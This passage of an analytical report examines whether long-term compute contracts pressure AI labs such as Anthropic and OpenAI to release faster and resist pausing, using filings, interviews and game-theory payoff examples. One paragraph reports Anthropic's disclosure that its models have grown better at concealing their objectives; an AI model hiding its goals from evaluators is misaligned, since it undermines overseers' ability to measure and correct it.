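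The effect on prices is less clear. Under a take-or-pay contract, an idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one, so a lab with spare capacity has a strong reason to cut prices and offer its models more widely. In 2026, however, the labs seem to have had too little capacity. R&D World reported in June that Anthropic and its peers were tightening usage limits and moving more automated work to metered pricing. Anthropic's costly short-term purchases in the third quarter also suggest a shortage. A lab short of machines would ration them with or without long-term contracts, so the contracts' effect on prices can be tested only when a lab has machines to spare.

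Nothing on the public record ties the date of a particular launch to a payment falling due. It's also hard to tell whether the contracts push labs to sell more or labs sign them because they already want to sell more. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that more compute would have "led to faster customer adoption and monetization", according to Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI buys compute in order to sell more, it planned to sell fast before the payments made that necessary.

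### What the companies have said about paying

In the risk factors section of its Form S-1, where a company lists the dangers to its business, Anthropic says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The State of AI explains that risk factors are legal statements about what management believes could go wrong, and that the company can be liable for them. Anthropic has therefore confirmed the first half of the mechanism, that it has large bills and needs fast growth to pay them, in a document its shareholders could use against it in court.

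A risk factor doesn't say how likely the problem is. Companies have good reason to include remote dangers, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. Anthropic's risk factors take up 94 of 335 pages. Some of them have proved useful, though. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had cautioned investors that it might not stay profitable as compute commitments came due, according to Augment Pulse, and it did make an operating loss in the third quarter. (Part of that loss came from the short-term compute, which the long contracts don't cover.)

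The statement about growth also doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model. Elsewhere in the filing, the company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that the insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Anthropic doesn't tell investors in either warning whether it would put revenue or caution first if the two conflicted.

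Mowshowitz finds a hint in the filing's tone, which he thinks plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right about the tone, but a company selling shares has reasons to sound that way whatever it intends to do. The State of AI points out that if Anthropic described the danger as frankly as its own staff do, it would give short sellers and lawyers suing the company material to use against it.

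OpenAI has published no similar statement. The closest equivalent is a private warning from Friar, who told other leaders that the company might be unable to pay for its compute contracts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Bisnow summarised in April 2026. OpenAI had missed its ChatGPT revenue goals for 2025 and several monthly goals since. Although the warning reached the public second-hand, it is in some ways stronger evidence than a risk factor, because no securities lawyer required it. OpenAI's leaders split over whether to keep spending so heavily on data centres, so the fear of unpayable bills gave them a reason to buy less compute as well as to sell more.

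### Evidence that the bills discourage stopping

The evidence that the payments make labs less likely to pause is much weaker. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the contracts of Anthropic's partners "are written around the brake never being pulled", but infers this mainly from the contracts' size. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause as its valuation climbed, but the timing doesn't show why it did so. Direct evidence would be a case in which a lab considered pausing and decided against it because of what it owed, but no such case is public.

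Even if no one refuses a pause outright, the payments could, for example, lead staff to spend less time testing a model before release. Coxon predicted this in his remark about skipped oversight steps, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

If declaring a safety threshold crossed would stop a profitable model, staff might also be inclined to find that the model falls just short. This is also an inference, though Anthropic has given some grounds for concern. Nolan reported that the company told investors its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Commercial pressure can more easily influence the judgement when the tests are inconclusive.

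OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, but never provided it, Fortune (2024) reported. A lab can't use compute for serving customers or training its next product while safety researchers are using it. But OpenAI broke this promise before it signed its largest contracts, so those contracts can't have been the reason.

Anthropic has also loosened some of its safeguards. Shortly before its share sale, it said that new models would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This may only mean fewer false alarms, which would please customers without reducing safety.

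Other effects would leave no record, because staff who expect managers to refuse a pause may never ask for one. Staff may also have money at stake. A participant in the online forum discussion *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* noted that employees paid partly in ownership of future profits would lose much of that pay if capabilities research stopped. Coxon acknowledged such an incentive when he said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", having quit two months before his shares vested. The incentive is real, but it is unknown whether it has kept anyone quiet.

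*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also gives a reason to expect any cutbacks in caution to happen where customers can't see them. Customers may trust a lab more if it refuses a controversial contract, but the lab gets no such benefit from delaying a training run or testing a model for another month, because customers don't see those decisions.

### What a fixed bill adds

A lab with no long contracts would also want revenue, and might also neglect safety to get it. OpenAI had not yet agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion when Jan Leike, who helped lead its Superalignment team, left in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025).

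The view is easier to defend as a claim that the payments add to existing pressure. In the earlier example, a six-month hold reduces a lab's revenue in 2029 by $36 billion a year, or 18%. If the lab rented compute as needed, it could cut its $117 billion annual bill by the same 18%, saving $21 billion and leaving it $15 billion worse off. With take-or-pay contracts, it would be worse off by the full $36 billion unless it found another use for the machines. On these assumptions, the contracts more than double the cost of the delay. The comparison somewhat favors the lab without contracts, which would probably have paid more for its compute or failed to find enough.

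A lab with fixed bills may also run out of money during a long pause, while one that can cut its costs may only shrink. This difference matters most for long pauses and for labs with small reserves, and much less for a company that stops for a few months with $250 billion available.

Pressure from contracts also differs from the pressure Coxon described. If all the leading labs paused together, none would have to fear losing customers to a rival's newer model, but each would still owe its suppliers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing implies that the company won't slow the development of frontier models on its own and that most such measures have to cover the whole industry. That suggests Anthropic sees its rivals as a bigger obstacle to slowing down than its bills. This is weak evidence, though, because a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown until somebody arranges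 one.

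## The case that the contracts only reflect what leaders already believe

Large compute commitments and fast releases could go together without either causing the other. Suppose a lab's leaders expect AI to match the best human scientists within two years, and expect to make a great deal of money from it. They will reserve as much compute as they think they can pay for and want to get new models to customers quickly. More sceptical leaders at another lab would do less of both. An outsider comparing the two labs would find that the one with bigger bills moved faster, even if nobody at either lab thought about the bills when setting a release date. If this explains the whole pattern, cancelling the contracts would change very little, because the leaders would still want to move fast.

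Some leaders expected spending on this scale before they signed for it. In 2024 Amodei guessed that most frontier labs were working at a scale of about $1 billion. He predicted a few billion in 2025, perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and $100 billion computing clusters by 2027, Data Center Dynamics reported. Anthropic signed its Microsoft contract about a year after he made these predictions, and the minimums it now owes Google and Amazon began only in 2026.

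Altman's stated reasons also fit this view. In October 2025 he explained OpenAI's infrastructure deals by his confidence in the value of coming models, even if current ones didn't fully justify the scale, according to *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* (2025), a summary of an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. He also gave a reason for releasing products early that is unrelated to paying for infrastructure. Society and technology "have to co-evolve", he said in a16z's transcript, so a company can't just "drop the thing at the end". He was defending Sora, OpenAI's video app, and a company can usually find a public-spirited reason for selling something, but he could sincerely hold that view however much OpenAI owed its suppliers.

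### How Amodei decides how much to buy

At the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said he felt "really solid" about the technology but worried about the timing of the money, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He explained that Anthropic had to decide then how much compute it would need in 2027. Its revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion, but he didn't know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little compute and could go bankrupt if it bought too much.

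His answer was to plan around 10th-percentile growth. "We think we're going to be okay in almost all worlds," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*.

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years. This is his phrase for AI as able as a Nobel laureate in most fields. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, since such AI would surely be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years, and possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

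Amodei then gave an example. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. If that grew tenfold twice, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. But if revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach only $250 billion. If the second tenfold rise came a year late, the lab would have $100 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill. Even with revenue of $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save him from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars and accepted that it might turn some customers away.

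This account supports the view that beliefs drive the purchases, but it also shows that Amodei takes the payments seriously. He bought less than his view of the technology would justify because he knew Anthropic would have to pay even if he was wrong. He suspected some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet", though he also said Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest players.

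### How Altman has defended OpenAI's purchases

On a podcast released at the end of October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, according to Ma (2025). PPC Land reported that he also said OpenAI was short of compute, and that ten times as much might bring in nearly ten times the revenue.

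A few days later he gave a fuller defence on X, writing that OpenAI would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and reach hundreds of billions by 2030, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025). He also wrote that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions or "otherwise lose in the market", ITPro reported. His defence was a forecast of fast growth, and unlike Amodei, he did not name a low-growth scenario in which OpenAI could still pay.

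By July 2026, Altman thought OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets", according to an interview summary titled *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026). Three months earlier, reports of missed revenue goals and a nervous finance chief had sent Oracle's shares down by roughly 5% and SoftBank's by nearly 10% (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's planned compute spending still rose by more than 40% between February and July, so its plans seem to have followed Altman's optimism more closely than his finance chief's doubts.

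The July interview also contains some of the best evidence against the view that the contracts only reflect beliefs. Altman recalled that in early 2025, OpenAI worried that its revenue might not keep up with its large compute purchases. As a hedge, it expanded into consumer apps, media and other businesses, partly so that they could use the compute if sales grew slowly, according to 龙's report *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on a Chinese financial news site. So by its chief executive's account, the compute purchases changed what OpenAI sold. He was admitting a mistake, which makes this more credible than an excuse would be.

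Altman now considers the hedge absurd, because revenue across the industry grew faster than anyone expected. OpenAI dropped several of the new businesses to free compute for coding. One was Sora, which Altman thinks would have been very successful. This suggests that the effect of the bills depends on what leaders believe about revenue. The same obligation can push a company into new products when its leaders doubt their sales forecast, and have almost no effect once they are confident in it. Altman was talking about product lines, though, and did not describe any effect on safety.

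### Telling the explanations apart

Belief in rapid progress could lead labs both to sign the contracts and to sell quickly, but so could rivalry. *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors* reports that Amodei has said companies must take risks to compete with each other and with authoritarian adversaries. A lab that fears falling behind will buy compute and release models quickly, whatever profits it expects.

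Cause and effect could also run the other way, with fast selling leading to contracts. Or the contracts could have a real effect on conduct. Each explanation leads to different predictions:

| Explanation | Timing | Labs that owe little | After leaders decide to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Contracts and faster selling both follow a rise in optimism or rivalry | Equally optimistic labs move just as fast | The lab slows, though the payments continue |
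| Reverse cause | Sales rise first and contracts follow | Labs owe little because they sell little | The lab slows and signs fewer new contracts |
| Real effect | Conduct changes after signing, or as payments grow | Equally optimistic labs are readier to hold back a model | The lab slows less than its leaders would like |

More than one of these can be true of the same lab.

There is good evidence that rising demand drove Anthropic's compute commitments in 2026, rather than the reverse. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft of its Form S-1 in June. Particle News reports that this demand strained Anthropic's compute supply and led it to secure more from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and to rent a large data centre linked to Elon Musk. Much of what Anthropic owes therefore results from fast sales growth, and critics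 who treat the size of those obligations as evidence of pressure have to allow for that.

The timing of a company's conduct is a weaker guide to the contracts' influence than it looks, because companies also react to bills they expect. OpenAI was already hedging in early 2025, before it signed its largest contracts. Someone who checked only whether its conduct changed after it signed with Oracle would miss the effect of expecting those bills.

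Comparing labs with different obligations doesn't settle much either. Google and Meta don't need AI revenue to pay for their compute, so if they released models as quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic, that would suggest compute bills aren't the main reason for the haste. But Google and Meta have their own reasons to hurry. A fair test would compare two labs with the same beliefs and similar products, one of which owed far less than the other.

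The shortage of compute also makes recent behaviour hard to interpret. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. A take-or-pay term has little effect on a lab that wants more compute than it has reserved, so neither critics nor defenders of the contracts can learn much from how labs behaved in 2026.

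### When the belief changes and the payments don't

The main reply to the common-cause argument is that even if a belief fully explains why a lab signed a contract, the contract remains in force after the belief changes. Someone may take out a large mortgage only because they expect to keep a well-paid job. If they later decide the job is wrong, they still have to pay the mortgage, and that may well affect whether they resign.

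AI compute contracts run much longer than the forecasts behind them. Amodei expected the "country of geniuses" within one to three years and found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions of dollars by 2030. Anthropic must keep making minimum payments to Google and Amazon well into the 2030s, even though its leaders will by then know far more about the technology, including how dangerous it is.

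So the useful test is a lab whose leaders come to think it should stop while its payments continue. Amodei has moved partway toward that view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that AI developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

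In the same month, Anthropic reported that its commitments had risen again. This is consistent with the essay, because Amodei wants laws that would slow every leading lab, and Anthropic needs compute to serve its customers even if research slows. He also doesn't hold the belief that he says would make Anthropic stop, so his promise remains untested.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has conceded that the company struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). This counts against the strongest form of the argument that leaders' beliefs explain both the contracts and the labs' conduct. If a lab simply did what its leaders believed was right, they would have little to struggle with. But commercial pressure comes from rivals and investors as well as compute bills, so the concession doesn't show how much the contracts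 contribute.

Altman has gone further than Amodei in dismissing financial pressure. He told *Vanity Fair* in October 2026 that if putting the mission first makes OpenAI's share price drop, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). That is easy to say before OpenAI has gone public, which it is expected to do in 2027, according to Parekh. OpenAI also relies on selling shares to pay for compute, so a lower share price would make its bills harder to pay.

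Another difficulty with waiting for leaders to change their minds is that people who owe hundreds of billions of dollars have a strong reason to go on believing that AI will be both profitable and safe. If the contracts influence beliefs in this way, leaders would sincerely say that they were following their own judgement, and the common-cause argument would seem correct even though the contracts were affecting conduct. No public evidence shows that this has happened at either lab, but it would be very hard to detect from outside.

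### How large a margin the planning rule gives

Leaders who foresee the problem can prepare for it by committing to less than they expect to be able to afford. The 10th-percentile rule is one way to do this, and Amodei's numbers give a rough idea of how much room it leaves.

He attached no probabilities to the $20 billion and $50 billion he mentioned in December 2025. For illustration, suppose $20 billion was the 10th percentile and the expected figure was about $32 billion, the geometric mean of $20 billion and $50 billion. A lab that signed only the contracts it could pay for with $20 billion in revenue could then meet them even if revenue came in 37% below expectations.

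Amodei also said that the size of the buffer depends mostly on his company's margins, meaning how much more customers pay than it costs to serve them. In a simplified example he gave Patel, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for research. The customers pay $150 billion. Leaving aside salaries and other costs, the lab's revenue could fall by a third and still cover the compute, which is roughly the same cushion as in the other example.

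That would be enough for a fairly long release hold. If a lab needs revenue to grow by 49% a year, a six-month hold puts later revenue 18% below plan, as in the earlier example, and a one-year hold puts it 33% below plan. A cushion of 37% would cover a hold of about 14 months.

But any part of the cushion used to absorb weak demand is no longer available to cover a hold. If weak demand had already put revenue 20% below expectations, the rest would cover a hold of only about seven months. Both could easily happen together, since a serious accident might persuade a lab to stop and also frighten its customers. Alternatively, a lab may find its models most alarming when they are most capable and selling best, in which case it would have more room than the rule requires.

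A lab would find it harder to cover its compute commitments during a research pause. Amodei told Patel that a lab can't simply keep serving its current models, because it would fall behind and lose its customers. Patel suggested that it would have about two months of good profits, a figure Amodei didn't endorse. Amodei's forecasts presumably assume that Anthropic keeps training new models and competing, even in the low scenario. He also pointed out that when demand disappoints, a lab has more compute left for research, which produces stronger models. A lab with weak sales can therefore try to win customers back with a better product, but not if it has paused research.

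According to EconoTimes, the rule is meant to keep Anthropic able to meet its obligations if demand falls short. In his reported remarks, Amodei doesn't present it as a way to pay for a pause, though money set aside for a shortfall in demand can also be used for that.

Anthropic's cash currently gives it far more room than the rule does. With its current cash and credit lines, it could survive for about three years if a pause immediately halved its revenue, and for a little over two if the pause eliminated its revenue entirely. These estimates assume that its non-compute costs stay level, and they exclude Google's further chips. So Anthropic could afford to act on a change of mind in 2027. Its annual payments will be much larger in 2029, so whether it could still do so then depends on how much of the money it has spent.

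Under the rule, a margin also doesn't build up when sales go well. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion, well above the higher of Amodei's two figures. If it had stopped signing contracts in December 2025, it would now have a very large margin. Instead, it raised its forecasts and signed more. Each new contract may have satisfied the rule, but together they committed most of the extra revenue.

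At DealBook, Amodei warned that a company can overextend itself if it says, "By 2027 or 2028 I need to make $200 billion a year." Anthropic now seems to need about that much by 2029. The target is easier to reach than it was in December 2025, because revenue would now have to triple rather than grow at least twentyfold. But a lab that wanted to be able to stop would have to leave some of its revenue in good years uncommitted, beyond the margin it needed to survive a bad year.

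OpenAI has less room to stop. Stan reports that its projected cash shortfall has shrunk, but it still needs years of outside funding. Altman's main regret about compute is buying too little. If he came to think that OpenAI should stop, he would need investors to keep funding the company after it gave up the growth they were paying for.

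## The case that buying capacity commits a lab to the race

A lab's contracts may also change what its rivals do. If OpenAI has to pay for its machines whatever happens, Anthropic may conclude that OpenAI will keep using them and that there is no point in waiting for it to slow down. OpenAI may think the same about Anthropic. Even if each lab signed its contracts for ordinary commercial reasons, they could still rule out a joint slowdown that both labs would once have preferred.

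### Limiting one's own choices to influence a rival

Precommitment means making a choice hard to reverse, so that others expect you to stick to it. Schelling, who discusses the idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy hoping for a retreat has to reconsider.

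Spence's *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) applied the idea to industry. An established firm can keep newcomers out by owning enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it normally stands idle. The capacity deters entry partly because the firm can't undo the investment.

But a newcomer might not believe the threat, because once it has entered, the established firm may earn more by sharing the market than by running every machine and pushing down the price. Capacity therefore deters a newcomer only if its owner would want to use it after the newcomer enters. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, the economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that Spence's result depended on this kind of unconvincing threat. An earlier version of that work, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1979), examined how an established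 firm's decisions shape what a newcomer expects after entering.

Suppose it costs 6 to buy the capacity for one unit of output and 4 to run it. A firm with no capacity will make another unit only if it can sell it for more than 10. A firm that has already spent the 6 will make it for anything above 4. Rivals can work this out, so they expect the second firm to keep producing at prices that would be unprofitable for them. AI data centres take years to build, and Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, attribute some of the deterrent effect to the time firms need to build capacity.

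A lab with take-or-pay contracts must pay whether or not it uses the compute, so another training run adds little to its costs.

### How one contract can end a joint pause

Two labs, A and B, each decide whether to continue developing more powerful models or pause. Capacity costs 10, and continuing carries an expected harm of 4, counting only harm the lab suffers or cares about. Each lab has revenue of 12 if both continue, or 13 if it continues alone. A lab that pauses alone loses 3, because customers leave for its rival. In the table, A's result comes first.

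| | Both labs can cancel | A must pay the 10 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Only A continues | −1, −3 | −1, −3 |
| Only B continues | −3, −1 | −13, −1 |
| Both continue | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

If both labs can cancel, two outcomes are stable. When both pause, a lab that breaks the pause would get −1 instead of 0. When both continue, a lab that pauses alone would get −3 instead of −2. Both labs prefer the joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.

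Now suppose A has signed a take-or-pay contract and B hasn't. If B pauses, A gets −1 by continuing and −10 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −2 by continuing and −13 by pausing. So A continues whatever B does. B can see this, and since it would then get −2 by continuing and −3 by pausing, it continues too. This rules out a joint pause, even though B could have cancelled its own contract at any time. B can't profitably pay A to pause either, because moving from joint continuation to a joint pause would lower A's payoff by 8 and raise B's by only 2.

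A has lost the 10 whatever it does next, so it sensibly ignores that amount and compares revenue with harm, which avoids the sunk cost fallacy. The cost of capacity was a reason to stop only before A signed.

Resale could make pausing the better choice for A again. A gets −1 by continuing alone, so it will pause only if it can recover more than 9 of the 10, which requires a resale value above 90%. Revenue from using the same machines to serve customers during the pause would also count toward that amount.

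The 90% figure depends entirely on the numbers in the example. If the expected harm were 8, A would need to recover only half of what it paid. If A could resell nothing, it would join a pause only if the expected harm exceeded 13, compared with 3 if it could cancel the contract. Being unable to cancel or resell therefore changes A's decision only when the expected harm is between 3 and 13.

The contract also matters less if continuing alone is very profitable. If a lab that continued alone had revenue above 14, it would gain by breaking a joint pause even if it could cancel its capacity. The labs would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their actual position this way, and many of their staff have said that no lab can slow down alone. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma would race even without long contracts, and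 only an enforceable agreement could stop them. But A's contract would still affect whether A accepted the agreement, since a joint pause would leave it with −10 instead of 0.

### When capacity drives a rival out

Capacity can also deter a rival, as Spence described. Suppose that a lab continuing alone has revenue of 16, and so gains 2 after paying for capacity and harm, while each lab would end up with −4 if both competed. Each now wants the other to withdraw. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, explains this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and one can win by visibly removing their steering wheel. If A signs a contract it can't cancel, B withdraws because it would get −3 instead of the −4 from competing, and A gains 2.

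The two cases have quite different consequences for safety. Both labs continue if the contract ends a joint pause, but if it drives out a rival, only one lab continues, and it has no close competitor.

Whether a firm leaves a market depends on how much of its investment it can recover. *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?* (Cabral and Ross, 2007) models an established firm that can flood the market to push a newcomer out. This works if the newcomer can get much of its money back by leaving. Once enough of the money is sunk, the newcomer will stay whatever happens, so the established firm stops fighting. Cabral and Ross contrast airlines, where sunk costs are low and many newcomers fail, with Archer Daniels Midland, which entered the market for the feed additive lysine in 1989. The company built a plant three times the size of the next largest in the world and used its spare capacity to persuade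 rivals to join a price-fixing agreement. US authorities later prosecuted it for the agreement.

The lysine case complicates the argument that sunk capacity prevents restraint. The producers had plenty of capacity and still agreed to hold back, because doing so raised their profits. AI labs might do the same if a slowdown let them keep selling existing models at good prices.

Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* considers an established firm that could avoid its fixed costs by leaving the market, and finds that a newcomer with a large capacity commitment can drive it out. Similarly, a lab that is free to cancel its compute contracts could join a pause, but it might also be easier for a rival to push aside. This risk gives labs a competitive reason to avoid flexible contracts even when they can get them.

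### OpenAI and Anthropic have matched each other

So far, the two leading labs look much more like the pair that lost their joint pause than like a winner and a rival that withdrew. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that in April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo headed "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, and described its own growth as "materially ahead and widening".

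Anthropic signed a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom in the same week rather than withdraw, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. In December 2025 it had told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over roughly a decade, for at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending was growing more slowly, at about threefold a year.

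This is good evidence against deterrence between the two leaders. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's contracts caused Anthropic's, because Anthropic was also buying to meet rising demand and must have been negotiating the Google and Broadcom deal well before OpenAI sent its memo.

Some companies even supply their competitors. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic at two data-centre clusters and trains its own model, Grok 5, at one of them, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison. A company that had bought capacity to push rivals out would probably not rent it to one of the strongest.

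Deterrence may work better on companies that haven't yet entered the race. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available*, the economist Shane Greenstein says that chip fabrication, gas generators and data-centre electricians are all scarce and that suppliers serve existing customers first. He considers this a harder barrier than newcomers faced in the dot-com period. The barrier could make the race somewhat safer, because Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that adding labs raises the total risk of catastrophe even when each lab puts a smaller share of its compute into research.

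### Visible, costly to reverse and believed

A commitment can influence a rival only if the rival can see it, reversing it would be costly for the lab, and the rival believes the lab will keep it. Actual compute contracts meet these conditions unevenly.

Rivals have long been able to see the headline amounts. Anthropic first publicly disclosed the exit terms of its largest contracts on 26 October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It had signed most of those contracts months earlier, so OpenAI would have had to guess how binding they were when making its own plans. Anthropic still has to guess about OpenAI's contracts, because most of their exit terms remain undisclosed.

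Backing out of its compute commitments would be very costly for Anthropic. Besides its non-cancellable contracts, Anthropic has $218 billion in commitments that it can partly cancel, according to AIStockWire. It can leave some contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver. For example, the analyst Nick Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline. Anthropic can't count on having that option when it wants to pause.

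The contracts also last longer than the chips. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. A lab that bought chips outright would be committed for about that long, while Anthropic's minimum payments commit it through several generations of hardware.

It is harder to judge whether rivals believe a lab's commitment, because they may doubt that the lab can pay. In April 2026 Altman and Friar issued a joint statement calling reports of friction over compute spending "ridiculous", according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026). They had good reason to deny the reports, since a rival that expected OpenAI to run short of money might decide to wait. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that a lab with huge commitments financed at peak memory prices would have the largest single exposure in the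 industry. By contrast, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Anthropic has enough cash to credibly promise to pay for the next two years, while OpenAI's promise depends more on investors.

Even a take-or-pay contract that met all three conditions would commit a lab only to paying for machines, and the lab could still choose what to run on them. Because the lab owes the money either way, continuing its research is cheaper than it was before the contract. But unlike the driver who removes the steering wheel, the lab can still change course, for instance by moving machines from research to serving customers. The contract would therefore convince a rival that the lab will stay in the race only if the rival believed that the lab preferred research to every other use of the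 machines.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for compute has exceeded supply. The paper infers that Anthropic sells customers less compute than they would buy so that it can keep machines for research. If so, a rival would be right to expect much of any new capacity Anthropic buys to go into its next model.

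### Whether labs buy capacity to influence rivals

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that it buys capacity to make rivals hold back. OpenAI came closest in its April memo, which told investors that "scale is now a real differentiator", but the advantage it described was in products and customers. It argued that a lab short of compute would struggle to improve its products and serve its users, while OpenAI could offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic had announced its powerful Mythos model and while Anthropic was considering a share sale. OpenAI was probably trying to reassure investors who had begun to prefer its rival.

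OpenAI gave Congress a different reason for building compute. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asked for a dedicated government supply that agencies could use to run frontier models in an emergency, and compared it to the US petroleum reserve. He mentions foreign adversaries in his letter but says nothing about influencing other American labs. Amodei has explained Anthropic's purchases in terms of expected sales and the risk of bankruptcy.

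The claim that labs buy capacity for strategic reasons comes from outsiders. *Memory Scarcity* argues that companies that have already paid for their machines should set prices low enough to discourage newcomers, and points to early signs of this in how Meta and SpaceX rent out capacity. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* argues that someone who controlled the world's only AI company would take their time building data centres. Neither argument shows what a lab intended when it signed a purchase commitment. A company would have legal reasons not to write down a plan to exclude competitors, so the labs' silence is only weak evidence that they have no such plan.

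The joint pause can disappear even if no lab meant to bind itself. In the two-lab example, B would still expect A to continue if A had signed purely to serve its customers. Intention matters more for the remedy, because a lab that bought too much by accident might welcome a way out, while one that wanted to bind itself would refuse it.

### What models of AI races add

Formal models of AI races mostly leave out long-term contracts, but they help show how much the contracts could matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

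Only racing is stable when that risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, much as in the two-lab example when both labs can cancel.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so their firms resemble labs that have already signed take-or-pay contracts and would pay little extra for more research. Firms in the model can still pace development, partly because a firm that pauses keeps earning from the capability it already has. So sunk capacity doesn't rule out restraint, provided that the danger is great enough and paused labs can go on selling. But the model's firms can't go bankrupt, which a lab with large fixed payments would worry about.

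What rivals can see also matters in their model. The longer a firm waits to deploy what it has built, the bigger the lead it can gain before its rival responds, so pacing is harder to sustain. Rivals can learn from a Form S-1 how much capacity a lab has bought, but not whether the lab is training a new model on it. They would also know that a lab that paused with its machines still running could restart quickly.

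Gan asks how much of the race comes from competition. In his illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule set the share of compute that each lab could use for research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would drop from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 75% from someone else's worked example and doesn't present it as an estimate.

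In the model, labs hurry for three reasons. They value early profits more than late ones, each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates, and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.083. The first two reasons account for only 0.0075 of the reduction that a lab forgoes, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the prize. When he removes the contest before the other two reasons, more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears.

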